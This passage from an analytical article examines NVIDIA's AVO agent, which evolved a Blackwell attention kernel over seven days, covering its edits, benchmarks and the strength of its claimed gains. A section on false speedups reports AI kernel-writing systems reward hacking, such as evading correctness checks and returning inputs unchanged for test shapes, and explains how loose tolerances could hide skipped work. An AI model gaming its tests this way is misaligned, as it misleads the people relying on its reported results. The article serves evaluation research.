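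A throughput gain of 10.5% shortens the running time by 9.5%, because the same work takes 1/1.105 of the time. AVO's kernel takes 2.69 milliseconds on the single long causal text in the table. At that speed, a lead of 3.5% would save about 0.09 milliseconds per call, and a lead of 0.4% would save about 0.01. The smallest lead is meaningful only if the timing is precise enough to detect it.

### Forty versions in seven days

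Over the seven days, the agent explored more than 500 directions and committed 40 versions, an average of one direction every 20 minutes and one version every 4.2 hours.

The kernel's speed rose in steps. The agent would commit several versions in a row that rearranged or refined details with no measurable effect on throughput, and then one version would bring a clear gain. AVO's commit rule allows versions that don't improve throughput. Chen and colleagues identify the five largest jumps at versions 8, 13, 20, 30 and 33.

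Version 8 interleaved the two matrix multiplications. For each block of keys, a kernel must compute the scores, apply softmax, and then multiply the resulting weights by V. The scores for the next block depend only on Q and K, so the tensor cores can compute them while the softmax warps process the current block, instead of sitting idle. Version 8 also switched to a bitmask for causal masking. Each bit records whether a query may attend to a particular key, so one 32-bit number covers 32 keys.

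Version 13 restructured the softmax, one of the main bottlenecks on Blackwell, so that it needed only a single pass.

The later jumps were more specialized. Version 20 removed a branch from the output rescaling, version 30 let the correction warps start earlier, and version 33 moved registers from one group of warps to others. Version 30 raised average throughput by only 1.1% without a mask and 0.4% with one. If that was among the five largest gains of the run, most of the other 35 versions can only have changed the speed slightly, though Chen and colleagues say their combined effect was substantial.

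Most of the absolute improvement came in the first 20 versions, as the agent moved from what Chen and colleagues call a naive implementation toward the two baselines. Half of the commits thus went into reaching performance that experts had already achieved, and the agent had FA4's source code as a guide. Versions 21 to 40 added much less speed, but most of what was new in the run came from them.

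On non-causal attention, versions 30 and 33 together raised average throughput by about 3.2%, while the finished kernel led cuDNN by at most 2.4% at long sequence lengths and tied with it at short ones. If the run had stopped after version 29, the agent's kernel would probably have been close to cuDNN but still slower on non-causal attention, which makes up half of the benchmark.

Long plateaus and sudden gains don't seem to be unique to AVO. The JustGoal agent, running on a newer model, showed a similar pattern when it wrote a kernel for the backward pass of attention. More than a dozen versions over 1.4 hours cut the running time by only 3%, from 1,320 to 1,278 microseconds. The agent then measured individual parts of the kernel and found that two kinds of data transfer were interfering with each other. Separating them cut the time by another 9% in one step, to 1,166 microseconds. Small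 edits can't do much about such a bottleneck, because the same resource limits the kernel until someone finds it and reorganizes the code around it.

### What the run cost

Chen and colleagues don't report how many tokens the agent used or what the run cost. The model's price per token isn't enough to estimate the cost, because an agent that reads compiler output and profiles continuously for a week could use very different numbers of tokens depending on how much of its history it rereads at each step.

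They also leave out the number of GPUs. NVIDIA's blog post describes the hardware only as "DGX B200 systems", the company's servers for these chips. If the search kept a single B200 busy for all seven days, it used 168 GPU-hours. Chen and colleagues budgeted one GPU per lineage in a later experiment with eight parallel lineages on the older H100, so this figure is plausible for the main run, but it is unconfirmed. Testing candidates on several GPUs at once would multiply it.

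Chen and colleagues also don't report how many times the supervisor stepped in. That number would help show how far the main agent got by itself, and how many of the five jumps followed a suggestion from the supervisor. They describe a single seven-day run, so it's unclear whether a second one would have reached the same speed or found the same improvements along the way.

The agent needed far less time than the specialists, but the paper omits figures, which NVIDIA has, that are needed to tell whether it was also cheaper.

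## Three changes the agent made to the kernel

Chen and colleagues explain three of the agent's edits in detail, from versions 20, 30 and 33. All three speed up the correction step, in which four warps rescale the running output of a query tile after a maximum score rises. The table shows how much faster each version ran than the one before it, as a geometric mean over the four sequence lengths.

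| Edit | Versions | Non-causal | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rescale without a branch | 19 to 20 | +8.1% | +1.6% |
| Start correcting the first tile earlier | 29 to 30 | +1.1% | +0.4% |
| Move registers between warps | 32 to 33 | +2.1% | about 0% |
| All three multiplied together | | +11.6% | +2.0% |

Each individual figure compares two neighboring versions of the kernel, so it depends on what the rest of the kernel looked like at that point. Chen and colleagues call these figures ablations, though an ablation usually means removing one part of a finished system and measuring the drop in performance.

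### Rescaling without a branch

FA4 skips most of the rescaling by first checking whether it is needed. Modal (2025), a cloud computing company that read FA4's source code before the paper appeared, counts the more efficient online softmax as one of the kernel's two mathematical tricks.

MLC's *Flash Attention 4*, a code walk-through of a kernel built on the same plan, shows how the check works. Each thread of a correction warp handles one row and sets a flag if that row needs rescaling. The 32 threads then vote on whether any flag is set. If none is, the warp leaves the output in tensor memory. If at least one is, the warp copies all 32 rows into registers, multiplies each by its factor (1 for rows that didn't need rescaling) and writes them back.

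Version 19 of AVO's kernel had a check of this kind, which slowed it in two ways. The threads had to synchronize for the check at every block of keys, even when no rescaling followed. The branch also prevented the kernel from using the faster type of memory fence. The kernel needs a fence because the tensor cores add the next product to the rescaled output, so they must not start before the correction warps' writes have arrived. Version 19 used the slower, blocking type, which makes the threads wait.

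In version 20 the agent removed the branch:

```
Version 19
    if any of the 32 rows needs rescaling:
        output = output × factor
    blocking fence

Version 20
    factor = 1.0 for every row that needs no rescaling
    output = output × factor
    non-blocking fence
```

The kernel now computes a rescaling factor for every row, and a select instruction replaces it with 1.0 where the row needs none. A select picks one of two values without sending threads down different paths.

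Suppose two rows both have a running output of (4, 6). In the first row, the maximum rises from 2 to 4, so the factor is exp(−2) = 0.135 and the output becomes (0.54, 0.81). In the second row, the maximum stays at 2, so the factor is 1.0 and the output is still (4, 6). Multiplying by 1.0 is exact in floating-point arithmetic, so the extra step adds no rounding error.

Without the branch, all 32 threads execute the same instructions and are back together before the next synchronization point. Chen and colleagues argue that this makes the non-blocking fence safe. The argument matters because a correctness test can miss a rare ordering error.

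The AVO paper also credits the edit with removing divergence, where the threads of a warp take different paths. But if version 19 voted the way FA4 does, all 32 threads got the same answer and were already on the same path. In that case, the gain came from dropping the vote and the blocking fence.

Multiplying by 1 takes little time, and Chen and colleagues consider the overhead negligible, but the correction warps must also copy a tile's output from tensor memory to registers and back. One tile of 128 × 128 numbers at four bytes each takes up 64 kilobytes, and version 20 presumably moves it both ways for every block of keys.

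This need not slow the kernel, because the copying runs alongside softmax. In *Flashattention Analysis*, a reading of FA4's source code, Zhang (2026) reports that the softmax warps pass on the factor before they start on the exponentials. The exponentials take about 1,000 cycles per tile, and the correction adds no time if it finishes within that time.

How much work the old check saved depends on how often it let a warp skip the rescaling. In Zhang's runs, the factor never fell below the 1/256 at which FA4 starts to rescale. Version 19, as Chen and colleagues describe it, skipped only when the maximum was unchanged. With random scores, the chance that the j-th block of keys contains a row's highest score so far is 1/j. A warp can skip only if this happens in none of its 32 rows, which has a probability of

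(1 − 1/j)³²

This chance is 3% at the tenth block and 36% at the 32nd, the last one in a non-causal text of 4,096 tokens. Over the whole text, a warp could skip about 15% of the time. Version 19 would therefore have spent time on the check at every block and gained little from it on short texts. The check would have been more useful on a text of 32,768 tokens, where the chance reaches 88% by the last block.

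At the finished kernel's top speed, a thread block takes about 2,800 cycles to process each block of keys, assuming the chip runs at its nominal clock rate. An 8.1% gain therefore saves a little over 200 cycles per block of keys.

Judging by the table, version 19 was about 10% slower than the finished kernel on non-causal attention, and so slower than both baselines. The agent's largest documented gain therefore mostly closed that gap. FA4 does not necessarily lose 8% to its own branch, because it still has the branch and the finished AVO kernel only ties with it on short non-causal texts.

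### Starting the correction earlier

In version 29, the correction warps waited until the tensor cores had multiplied the weights of both query tiles by V. Version 30 lets them start on the first tile as soon as its own product is ready:

```
Version 29
Tensor cores  | tile 1 × V | tile 2 × V |
Correction    | wait       | wait       | tile 1 | tile 2 |

Version 30
Tensor cores  | tile 1 × V | tile 2 × V |
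Correction    | wait       | tile 1     | tile 2 |
```

The timeline leaves out the QKᵀ multiplications and the softmax. The overlap is safe because the two outputs occupy separate parts of tensor memory (in MLC's kernel, each has its own 128 of the 512 columns), so correcting the first tile can't disturb the numbers that the tensor cores are writing for the second. Zhang points out that a kernel with only one query tile couldn't overlap the work this way, because the correction would conflict with the next product for the same tile.

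The second product takes 512 cycles on the tensor cores, but the edit gained only 1.1% on non-causal attention, or about 30 cycles per block of keys. Most of the correction warps' idle time had evidently not been delaying other work.

Chen and colleagues describe the correction warps as "normalizing" the output here, which could refer to the division by ℓ at the end. In that case, the wait would have occurred only once per thread block, and removing it would have saved at most 512 of about 88,000 cycles (0.6%) on a text of 4,096 tokens, and a smaller share on longer texts. The measured gain was larger than that, which suggests that the wait recurred throughout the loop.

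FA4 seems to have had a similar handoff already. According to Zhang, the warp that starts FA4's matrix multiplications sends a separate signal when each tile's final output is ready. The edit may have brought this part of the agent's kernel closer to FA4's design.

### Moving registers to the correction warps

Version 32 still divided the SM's 2,048 warp-registers the way FA4 does. Version 33 took eight from each of the eight softmax warps, which freed 64, enough to give eight more to each of the other eight warps.

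Other Blackwell kernels divide the same number of registers differently. *Ask, Don't Equip* (2026) describes a kernel that a coding agent wrote later in the year. It allocates fewer registers to correction than FA4 does.

| Kernel | Softmax (8 warps) | Correction (4 warps) | Other roles (4 warps) | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FA4 and AVO version 32 | 192 | 80 | 48 | 1,536 + 320 + 192 = 2,048 |
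| AVO version 33 | 184 | 88 | 56 | 1,472 + 352 + 224 = 2,048 |
| MLC | 200 | 64 | 48 | 1,600 + 256 + 192 = 2,048 |
| *Ask, Don't Equip* | 192 | 64 | 64 | 1,536 + 256 + 256 = 2,048 |

The agent made the change because profiling showed that the correction warps were spilling values. A thread that needs to hold 88 values at once but can use only 80 registers has to store the other eight in slower memory and reload them. With 88 registers, the correction warps spilled fewer values.

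The softmax warps could spare the registers because AVO's kernel processes the scores in small fragments, so it needs fewer registers at any one time. In FA4, each softmax thread holds a whole row of 128 scores, and Zadouri and colleagues count up to 64 more registers for the resulting weights, for a total of up to 192 before any temporary values.

According to Chen and colleagues, this edit helped because version 30 had the correction warps work alongside the second product. That put them on the critical path, the chain of steps that determines the total running time, so any time they lost reloading spilled values delayed the whole kernel. In version 29 they first had to wait for a late signal, which extra registers couldn't make come sooner.

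This is plausible, but Chen and colleagues don't report trying the new split on version 29. In that version too, the correction had to finish before the next product, so extra registers might already have helped. The earlier edit may only have made the spilling easier to spot, because long waits no longer dominated the profile.

Finding the new split may not require much insight. In steps of eight registers, exactly 100 splits use the whole budget and leave each softmax warp at least 160 registers and every other warp at least 24, and a simple script could test them all. By September 2026, *Benchmarking Attention for Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) was giving agents a prompt that described FA4's parameter search space as "exhausted". The prompt listed register counts among the numeric values and told the agents to rewrite the kernel's code instead.

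### Why causal attention gained so little

Together, the three edits raised throughput by 11.6% without a mask and by 2.0% with one. Chen and colleagues attribute the difference in the branch-free rescaling's gains to the mask. Version 20 uses the branch-free code only for key blocks without masked entries and keeps the branch for the rest.

This can account for only a small part of the gap, because a causal kernel skips fully masked key blocks, and few of the blocks it does process contain masked entries. If it processes 256 queries at a time, as FA4 does, only the last two key blocks for each group of queries are partly masked. For one head and a text of 4,096 tokens, 32 of the 272 key blocks processed are partly masked, or 12%. At 32,768 tokens, it is 256 of 16,512, or 1.6%. If the branch took the same time in every block, removing it from the unmasked blocks should have raised causal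 throughput by 7 to 8%, but the measured gain was 1.6%.

Something else must have been limiting the causal kernel, and the softmax is a likely candidate. The tensor cores can't multiply a tile's weights by V until they have both the weights and a corrected output to add the product to. If the softmax produces the weights after the correction is done, speeding up the correction doesn't help.

On causal attention, the finished kernel was 5.0% to 10.5% faster than FA4, but the three edits together sped it up by only about 2%. Most of the lead must come from other parts of the kernel, which Chen and colleagues describe only briefly or not at all.

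### Fixed-shift softmax

Later work removes the correction step from the loop by subtracting a constant, instead of the running maximum, from a row's scores. This works because subtracting the same number from every score in a row leaves the softmax unchanged.

For a row with scores 1, 2, 4 and 3 and values 10, 20, 30 and 40, subtracting a constant of 3 from each score gives exponentials of 0.135, 0.368, 2.718 and 1. The exponentials sum to 4.22 and the weighted values to 130.26, so the output is 130.26 / 4.22 = 30.86. A running maximum gives the same output, but with a constant the correction warps have nothing to rescale.

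*Efficient FlashAttention on Blackwell via Fixed-Shift Softmax and Persistent Scheduling*, by researchers at Meta and Colfax Research, applies this to non-causal attention with d = 128. The kernel needs 12 warps instead of 16. It was 13.0% faster than FA4 on average across six sequence lengths. It peaked at 1,787 TFLOPS on one text of 32,768 tokens, which is 7% above AVO's best result, but the two kernels were measured on different machines.

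The comparison with AVO isn't quite like for like, because AVO's kernel still adjusts to the actual scores, whereas a constant works only if the scores stay within a suitable range. Outside that range, the exponentials can overflow or vanish. The researchers tested one set of normally distributed random inputs per sequence length, which doesn't show that every model's scores would stay in range.

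The fixed-shift kernel is also less accurate, with a relative output error of up to 0.52%, compared with 0.24% for FA4. Much of this may come from a second change, which replaces all the hardware exponentials in the kernel's main loop with a faster approximation. The researchers haven't measured the two changes separately, so it's unclear how much of the 13% came from removing the correction. Differences in how the two kernels start up also affect the timings.

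Their causal kernel takes each row's constant from its first block of keys and keeps the hardware exponentials. It also has no correction during the main loop, but it was 1.5% slower than FA4. The researchers explain that causal tiles have shorter loops, which leave less independent matrix multiplication to run while the softmax warps compute the weights. The tensor cores still have to wait for the weights, even without the correction.

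AVO's small causal gains fit this explanation. But loop length can't be the whole reason, because the fixed-shift kernel was also 1.4% slower at 32,768 tokens, where a group of queries goes through 129 key blocks on average. That kernel's numerical checks, and the extra launch that recomputes any tile that fails them, may account for some of the slowdown.

FlashDecoding++, a system that predates both kernels, used a precomputed maximum as a fixed shift to avoid rescaling during decode. Applying a fixed shift to the prefill kernel changed the algorithm, whereas AVO's agent kept online softmax and sped up its correction step. The fixed-shift kernel was faster on non-causal attention.

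The agent-written kernel in a later paper, *Ask, Don't Equip*, still has a group of correction warps that rescale the output in tensor memory. These warps also have to finish and write out the result, which the paper lists among the kernel's remaining inefficiencies because a separate warp could do it.

### The claim of hardware-level reasoning

Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent shows "genuine hardware-level reasoning rather than superficial code transformations". They argue that each edit required the agent to consider several aspects of the chip together, such as synchronization and memory ordering in the first edit.

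The branch-free rescaling is the best evidence that the agent did more than copy FA4. The agent had FA4's source code in its knowledge base, including the check, but removed the check from its own kernel. It also changed the fence when it removed the branch. Changing the fence without removing the branch would have risked wrong results, so the agent had to recognize, or find out by trial, that the branch had to go first.

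The individual techniques are mostly familiar. GPU programmers routinely replace short branches with selects, and FA4-style kernels already multiply some rows by 1. FA4 also has something similar to the separate signals for each tile, and the register edit changes three numbers. Giving up FA4's skip to use a lighter fence may be new, since neither Zadouri and colleagues nor MLC describe it. Outsiders can't easily confirm this, because cuDNN is closed source and could contain the same trick, and FA4 is the only kernel Chen and colleagues name in the agent's knowledge base.

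The edits are hardware-level engineering, not just rearranged code. It is harder to tell from the finished kernel whether the agent reasoned its way to them. It explored more than 500 directions to produce 40 versions, so it also relied heavily on trial and error, as human kernel engineers do. Its logs, including the failed attempts, would show how often it correctly predicted an edit's effect before testing it.

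## Whether the measured gain holds up

The 10.5% lead over FA4 is AVO's largest across eight configurations, and the agent had a week to optimize for those same eight. Chen and colleagues also report smaller leads for AVO's kernel in two broader comparisons, one against throughput figures from the FA4 paper and one on 80 input shapes.

### Comparison with published figures

The same kernel can run at different speeds on two machines with the same type of GPU, because drivers, temperatures and clock speeds differ. The NVIDIA researchers avoided this problem in their main comparison by running AVO's kernel, FA4 and cuDNN on their own B200s. They also compared AVO's throughput with the figures Zadouri and colleagues had published for the other two.

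| AVO's lead | All kernels on NVIDIA's machines | Baseline figures from the FA4 paper |
|---|---|---|
| Causal, over FA4 | 5.0 to 10.5% | 3.7 to 8.8% |
| Causal, over cuDNN | 0.4 to 3.5% | 3.6 to 7.5% |
| Non-causal, over FA4 | no clear lead up to 8,192 tokens | 2.3 to 3.9% |
| Non-causal, over cuDNN | no clear lead up to 8,192 tokens, then 1.8 to 2.4% | 1.4 to 3.4% |

AVO's kernel beat the published figures in all eight configurations. However, the two baselines shifted in opposite directions. If the ends of the causal ranges belong to the same configurations, FA4 ran 1 to 2% slower on NVIDIA's machines than in the FA4 paper, while cuDNN ran 3 to 4% faster. A faster or slower machine would have shifted both the same way, so small differences in software versions or settings may be the reason. The hardware is also slightly uncertain, because the FA4 paper's appendix lists a B100, a related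 GPU, while its main text refers to the B200.

Differences of this size are common. The JustGoal researchers (Chen, Peng and colleagues) timed FA4's backward pass on B200s in several rounds, and results for the same kernel and input differed by 8 to 15% between rounds. They therefore calculated each speedup only from kernels timed together. By that standard, NVIDIA's side-by-side measurements are better evidence than the comparison with published figures. AVO's causal lead over FA4 appears in both comparisons, and when the JustGoal researchers timed AVO's kernel, it was on average 1.18 times as fast as the open-source library. AVO's causal lead over cuDNN is less certain because it is no larger than the unexplained shift in cuDNN's speed.

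### Results on 80 input shapes

A kernel optimized for a benchmark may perform better on it than elsewhere. The agent could choose its register split and order of work to suit sequences of 4,096 to 32,768 tokens, and the scoring function would not have penalized a kernel that was slow at other lengths.

The commit rule can also accept a version because of timing noise. Suppose a new version is no faster than the record, but its measured speed comes out 0.5% too high. The agent can commit it as an improvement, which inflates the record. Measuring the finished kernel again corrects this error, but it can't show how the kernel performs on other inputs.

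Chen and colleagues tested batches of 1, 2, 4, 8 and 16 texts at eight lengths from 1,024 to 131,072 tokens, each with and without a causal mask. The scoring function had included only 8 of these 80 combinations. The largest combination has 2.1 million tokens in total, 64 times as many as any in the main test.

| Kernel | Average lead over FA4 | Faster than FA4 | Average lead over cuDNN | Faster than cuDNN |
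|---|---|---|---|---|
| MHA | 3.03% | 74 of 80 | 9.97% | 68 of 80 |
| GQA | 2.45% | 68 of 80 | 7.07% | 75 of 80 |

The averages, which are geometric means, show that the kernel's gains extend beyond its original benchmark. For MHA, it was slower than FA4 in 6 of the 80 combinations and slower than cuDNN in 12, so it was faster than both in at least 62.

AVO's lead over FA4 averages 3.03% for MHA and 2.45% for GQA. A user who already picks the faster baseline for each shape would gain less, because that baseline is always at least as fast as FA4. For most purposes, these averages are better estimates of the general gain than 10.5%.

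The average lead over FA4 is smaller than the smallest causal lead in the main test, which was 5.0%. The agent could have overfitted its kernel to the benchmark, but the smaller lead could also arise because half of the 80 combinations are non-causal, and the kernel had no clear non-causal lead on shorter texts in the main test. The 80 individual results would settle the question, but Chen and colleagues publish only averages and win counts.

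The test varied only batch size, text length and mask, and all texts in a batch had the same length. A server that answers many users at once receives prompts of very different lengths. For this reason, *FlashInfer-Bench* takes its test inputs from models serving real prompts, but Chen and colleagues used it only for other kernels.

### Why FA4 overtook cuDNN

cuDNN was faster than FA4 in the main causal tests but slower across the 80 combinations. In those combinations, AVO's kernel was 9.97% faster than cuDNN and 3.03% faster than FA4 on MHA, so FA4 must have been about 6.7% faster than cuDNN on average (1.0997 / 1.0303 = 1.067).

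The longest texts explain part of the reversal. The next table shows AVO's average lead at 65,536 and 131,072 tokens.

| Texts per batch | MHA, over cuDNN | MHA, over FA4 | GQA, over cuDNN | GQA, over FA4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 11.94% | 1.77% | 7.68% | 1.07% |
| 4 | 21.10% | 1.35% | 8.59% | 1.15% |
| 8 | 23.92% | 1.89% | 9.04% | 1.24% |
| 16 | 22.70% | 3.42% | 9.13% | 1.29% |

In this table, AVO and FA4 stay close together, while cuDNN falls well behind both. The main test could not have shown this because its batches had at most 32,768 tokens, and the smallest batch here has four times as many.

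But these 16 combinations can't explain the whole reversal. Without them in the MHA average, AVO is still 7.6% faster than cuDNN across the remaining 64, and FA4 is about 4% faster. cuDNN must have been slow elsewhere too, perhaps on short texts or on single long ones, which the table leaves out.

Zadouri and colleagues describe a problem that could explain cuDNN's trouble with long texts. The GPU keeps recently used data in a cache shared by all its SMs. If thread blocks running at the same time need the same keys and values, most of them can read from this cache instead of the slower HBM. For causal attention, FA4 finishes one text before starting the next, and works through the heads in groups whose keys and values fit in the cache. At 131,072 tokens, the keys and values take up 67 megabytes for one head and about 1.07 gigabytes for 16. A kernel that processed them in a less efficient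 order would have to read from HBM more often as texts got longer.

This would also fit the smaller gap for GQA, which has fewer keys and values to keep in the cache. It is still a guess, because cuDNN's source code isn't public.

### Changing versions of the baselines

The FA4 paper reported a speedup of up to 1.3 times over cuDNN 9.13. Chen and colleagues tested version 9.19.1, which had adopted techniques from FA4 and was faster than FA4 on causal attention.

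FA4 was at least 1.1 times as fast as cuDNN 9.13, but cuDNN 9.19.1 was at least 1.4% faster than FA4 on causal attention. Even allowing for different machines, this implies that cuDNN's causal kernel sped up by roughly 12% or more between the two versions, which exceeds AVO's largest lead over either baseline in the main test.

Zadouri and colleagues measured both cuDNN 9.13 and a newer version, and the comparison with published figures must have used the newer one. AVO's kernel beat FA4's published causal figures by at least 3.7%, so it would have led cuDNN 9.13 by at least 14%, but Chen and colleagues report a lead of 3.6 to 7.5%.

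The size of a measured gain depends on the baseline. *Ask, Don't Equip* reports that an agent-written Blackwell kernel from November 2026 was 1.46 times as fast as FA4 across 154 test scenarios, but only 1.07 times as fast as the fastest available implementation. AVO's lead was also measured against particular baseline versions, from early 2026, so it doesn't show how AVO's kernel compares with what a user can install today.

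### What the baselines cover

AVO's attention kernel has a much narrower job than FA4. It computes the forward pass in BF16 with a head dimension of 128. FA4 also supports:

- head dimensions of 64, and the mixed 192 and 128 that the model DeepSeek-V3 uses
- FP16, another 16-bit number format
- batches of texts with different lengths
- the backward pass for training, including a mode that gives identical gradients every time

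The backward pass needs a different design. It has five matrix multiplications instead of two, and its main bottleneck is shared memory. For one tile, Zadouri and colleagues calculate 3,328 cycles of shared memory traffic, compared with 2,560 cycles of matrix multiplication and 1,024 of exponentials. AVO's improvements to the correction step would help little there. In October 2026, the JustGoal researchers still found no publicly released backward kernel from a specialized kernel agent to compare with FA4's.

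FA4 supports more variants than AVO's kernel, but it compiles a separate kernel for each one (in about 2.5 seconds for a forward kernel), so unused features don't necessarily slow it down. The wider scope mainly makes more work for the developers, who have to keep a shared code base working for many cases. The speed comparison is therefore fair for the cases that both kernels handle, but AVO's kernel can't replace FA4 as a library.

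### False speedups in AI-written kernels

A kernel that skips part of its work is faster than one that does all of it, so an agent that searches for speed will also find weaknesses in the correctness test. Researchers call this reward hacking.

The best-known case of false speedups dates from February 2025, when the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, an evolutionary system for writing kernels. Sakana claimed its kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary PyTorch code. Within days, outside programmers found that some of the speedups were false. Sakana acknowledged that its system had exploited a memory flaw in the evaluation code that let some kernels avoid the correctness check.

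Newer models have found similar loopholes. *KernelBench-Verified* (Chen, Peng and colleagues, 2026) describes a kernel written by GPT-5.5 for ReLU, an operation that replaces negative numbers with zero. When the input's shape matched one from the test, the kernel returned the input unchanged, for an apparent speedup of 374 times. This is correct only if the input contains no negative numbers.

Other kernel-writing agents have also produced reward hacks. *CompoundingKernel* (Qu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that Amazon researchers tested on SOL-ExecBench, NVIDIA's own benchmark for agent-written kernels. The benchmark's developers had rejected 589 submissions from their own agent runs, or 14.5%, as reward hacks. The Amazon system found hacks of its own during its search, and the researchers had to add new checks to stop them.

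Some false speedups are honest mistakes. In the JustGoal experiments, one agent read a timer's milliseconds as microseconds, which made its kernel look a thousand times faster than it was. Another timed its kernel on inputs it had generated itself. The researchers found these errors when they remeasured the kernels.

Correctness tests can also miss errors that nobody was trying to hide. One kernel in the same study left out one of its two required outputs, and the official test didn't detect the omission. Qu and colleagues found a kernel that passed on every input shape in the benchmark but overflowed on unusually large values. They discarded it, although this cut their best speedup on that problem from 1.62x to about 0.48x.

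### How well AVO's checks rule out errors

Two correct attention kernels rarely give exactly the same output, because they round numbers at different points. A test therefore has to allow some error. FlashInfer-Bench accepts an output y for most kernels if every element satisfies

|y − y_ref| ≤ ε_abs + ε_rel · |y_ref|

where y_ref is the reference output and the two ε values set the tolerance. It also rejects any output that contains infinite or undefined values.

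The absolute tolerance, ε_abs, has to be chosen carefully for long texts. Attention outputs are weighted averages, and an average of many random numbers centered on zero is close to zero. If queries, keys and values all come from a standard normal distribution, the typical size of an output over N keys is √(e/N), where e ≈ 2.718. That is 0.026 for 4,096 keys and 0.009 for 32,768.

Suppose ε_abs is 0.01. At 32,768 tokens without a mask, a kernel that skipped 4 of the 256 key blocks would do about 1.6% less work, and its outputs would typically be off by only 0.001. It would probably pass the test, and it would gain about as much speed as AVO's kernel does over cuDNN on some texts.

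A stricter method is to calculate the result in higher precision, measure a trusted kernel's error against it, and allow the new kernel a small multiple of that error. The JustGoal researchers recommended this method to their agents.

Chen and colleagues don't specify the error tolerance or the test inputs for AVO's main run. Their safeguards are a score of zero for wrong output, the commit rule, FA4's timing script and ten repeated measurements. The test on 80 input shapes used the same correctness checks and timing method.

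The JustGoal study provides an independent check, since it compared only kernels that passed the official FlashAttention correctness standard, including AVO's. There is no sign that AVO's kernel skips work. Its speed is also physically plausible, because its peak throughput is 74% of the hardware limit, whereas many false speedups in the past were impossibly large.

Rare timing errors are harder to rule out. If a kernel gives a wrong result once in 100,000 launches because one warp reads data too early, a test with 100 launches has only a 0.1% chance of finding the error. The lighter memory fence in version 20 carries this kind of risk. Chen, Peng and colleagues warn that a limited number of test runs can't prove that any kernel they tested is safe, including their own.

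Qu and colleagues describe a more demanding procedure, in which their system checks each record-setting kernel for memory errors and tests it on extreme values and on input shapes outside the benchmark. Before submitting a kernel to the public leaderboard, they repeat the tests with several sets of random inputs, and a person approves the submission. AVO's kernel may well pass such tests, but Chen and colleagues don't report any for the main run. A company would want to see such results before using the kernel in production.

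### Whether the kernels are public

Chen, Peng and colleagues list AVO among the systems with publicly released kernels, and they timed its kernel on ten input shapes, so some version must have been available outside NVIDIA by October 2026. But the only source they cite for AVO is its paper, which does not name a code repository, and NVIDIA's August blog post does not describe a release. In May 2026, the paper's page on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data, listed no models, datasets or demos.

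It is therefore unclear where NVIDIA released the kernel, under what license, and whether the released version is exactly the one in the paper.

The GitHub project *AVO research notes* is an outside developer's notebook, not an official release. It includes a copy of the paper and a log of an attempt to build a similar system for Ampere, the GPU generation before Hopper. According to its description, the project contains mainly documentation, and the runnable code is in a separate repository.

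## The same agent on other kernels and on ARC-AGI-3

NVIDIA has also used its agent on a kernel closely related to the multi-head attention kernel, on five other kernels and on a set of puzzle games. The kernel speedups ranged from a few percent to fourfold, depending largely on the code the agent's kernels were compared with.

### Adapting the kernel to grouped-query attention

Many current models use grouped-query attention, in which groups of query heads share keys and values to save memory. The arithmetic for each query head stays the same, and the kernel only has to read the keys and values from a different place. With 32 query heads and 4 sets of keys and values, query heads 0 to 7 read the first set, heads 8 to 15 the second, and so on.

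Chen and colleagues report that the agent adapted its finished MHA kernel without guidance in about 30 minutes, or 0.3% of the time it had spent on the original. They don't list the edits. A correct version needs little more than new indexing. A fast one might also change the order in which thread blocks run, so that query heads with the same keys run together and read them from the cache. For a text of 32,768 tokens, each set of keys and values takes up 16.8 megabytes, so separate sets for 32 heads would need 537 megabytes, while four shared sets need 67.

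The tests used two configurations from Qwen3, Alibaba's family of open models. Both have 32 query heads, but Qwen3-30B-A3B has 4 sets of keys and values and Qwen3-8B has 8. The text lengths and masks were the same as in the main run, which made 16 combinations, and AVO's kernel beat both baselines in all of them.

| Largest lead | Over cuDNN | Over FA4 |
|---|---|---|
| GQA, causal | 7.0% | 9.3% |
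| GQA, non-causal | 6.0% | 4.5% |

AVO's lead over cuDNN was larger on GQA than on multi-head attention (MHA), where it was up to 3.5% with a causal mask and 2.4% without one. This is surprising because the agent had spent a week tuning the kernel on MHA and only half an hour on GQA. cuDNN's GQA code may have had more room for improvement at these lengths. On the wider set of 80 input shapes, however, AVO's average lead over cuDNN was smaller for GQA than for MHA.

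Chen and colleagues conclude that the agent's optimizations are not specific to the configurations it trained on. The results support this, but GQA is a mild test. Branch-free rescaling, the earlier correction and the new register split are all in the kernel's inner loop, which GQA hardly changes. A different head dimension would have been a harder test, because it changes the size of the running output and the number of registers each thread needs.

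The 30 minutes may matter more in practice than the exact size of the lead. Libraries such as FA4 have to support many variants of attention, and an agent that can adapt a finished kernel to a new variant in half an hour would greatly reduce that work.

### Five other kernels

For each of the other five kernels, the researchers used the same agent and supplied a new correctness test and benchmark.

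| Kernel | GPU and time | Baseline | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| GatedDeltaNet | B300, 7 days | Flash Linear Attention | up to 4.1 times as fast |
| Triangle attention | B300, 7 days | NVIDIA's cuEquivariance | 4.7 to 5.5% less time |
| Fused FP8 mixture-of-experts | B200, 24 hours | FlashInfer-Bench reference | 1.604 times as fast |
| MXFP4 grouped matrix multiplication | B200, 24 hours | OpenAI's Triton reference | 1.102 times as fast |
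| MiniMax Sparse Attention | B200, 24 hours | MiniMax's own kernel | 1.492 times as fast |

The last three results are geometric means over all the workloads tested, while 4.1 is the best single result for GatedDeltaNet. The B300 is a newer Blackwell GPU.

GatedDeltaNet is a form of linear attention, which replaces the comparison of every token with every other by a memory of fixed size. For each head, the model keeps a matrix S and updates it at every token t:

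Sₜ = αₜ Sₜ₋₁ (I − βₜ kₜkₜᵀ) + βₜ vₜkₜᵀ

The output is Sₜqₜ. Here qₜ, kₜ and vₜ are the token's query, key and value, I is the identity matrix, and αₜ and βₜ are numbers between 0 and 1 that the model computes. αₜ controls how fast old contents fade, and βₜ controls how far the new value replaces the value stored under the same key. For example, if the memory holds the value 10 under a key of length 1, and a new token has the same key and the value 20, then with α = 1 and β = 0.5 the stored value becomes 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 20 = 15.

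The computation grows only in proportion to the length of the text, but each state depends on the one before, which makes it harder to keep a GPU busy. The agent's largest gain came with eight texts of 4,096 tokens, where running time fell from 1.785 to 0.435 milliseconds. This may be because eight texts give the GPU eight times as many independent chains of states as one long text.

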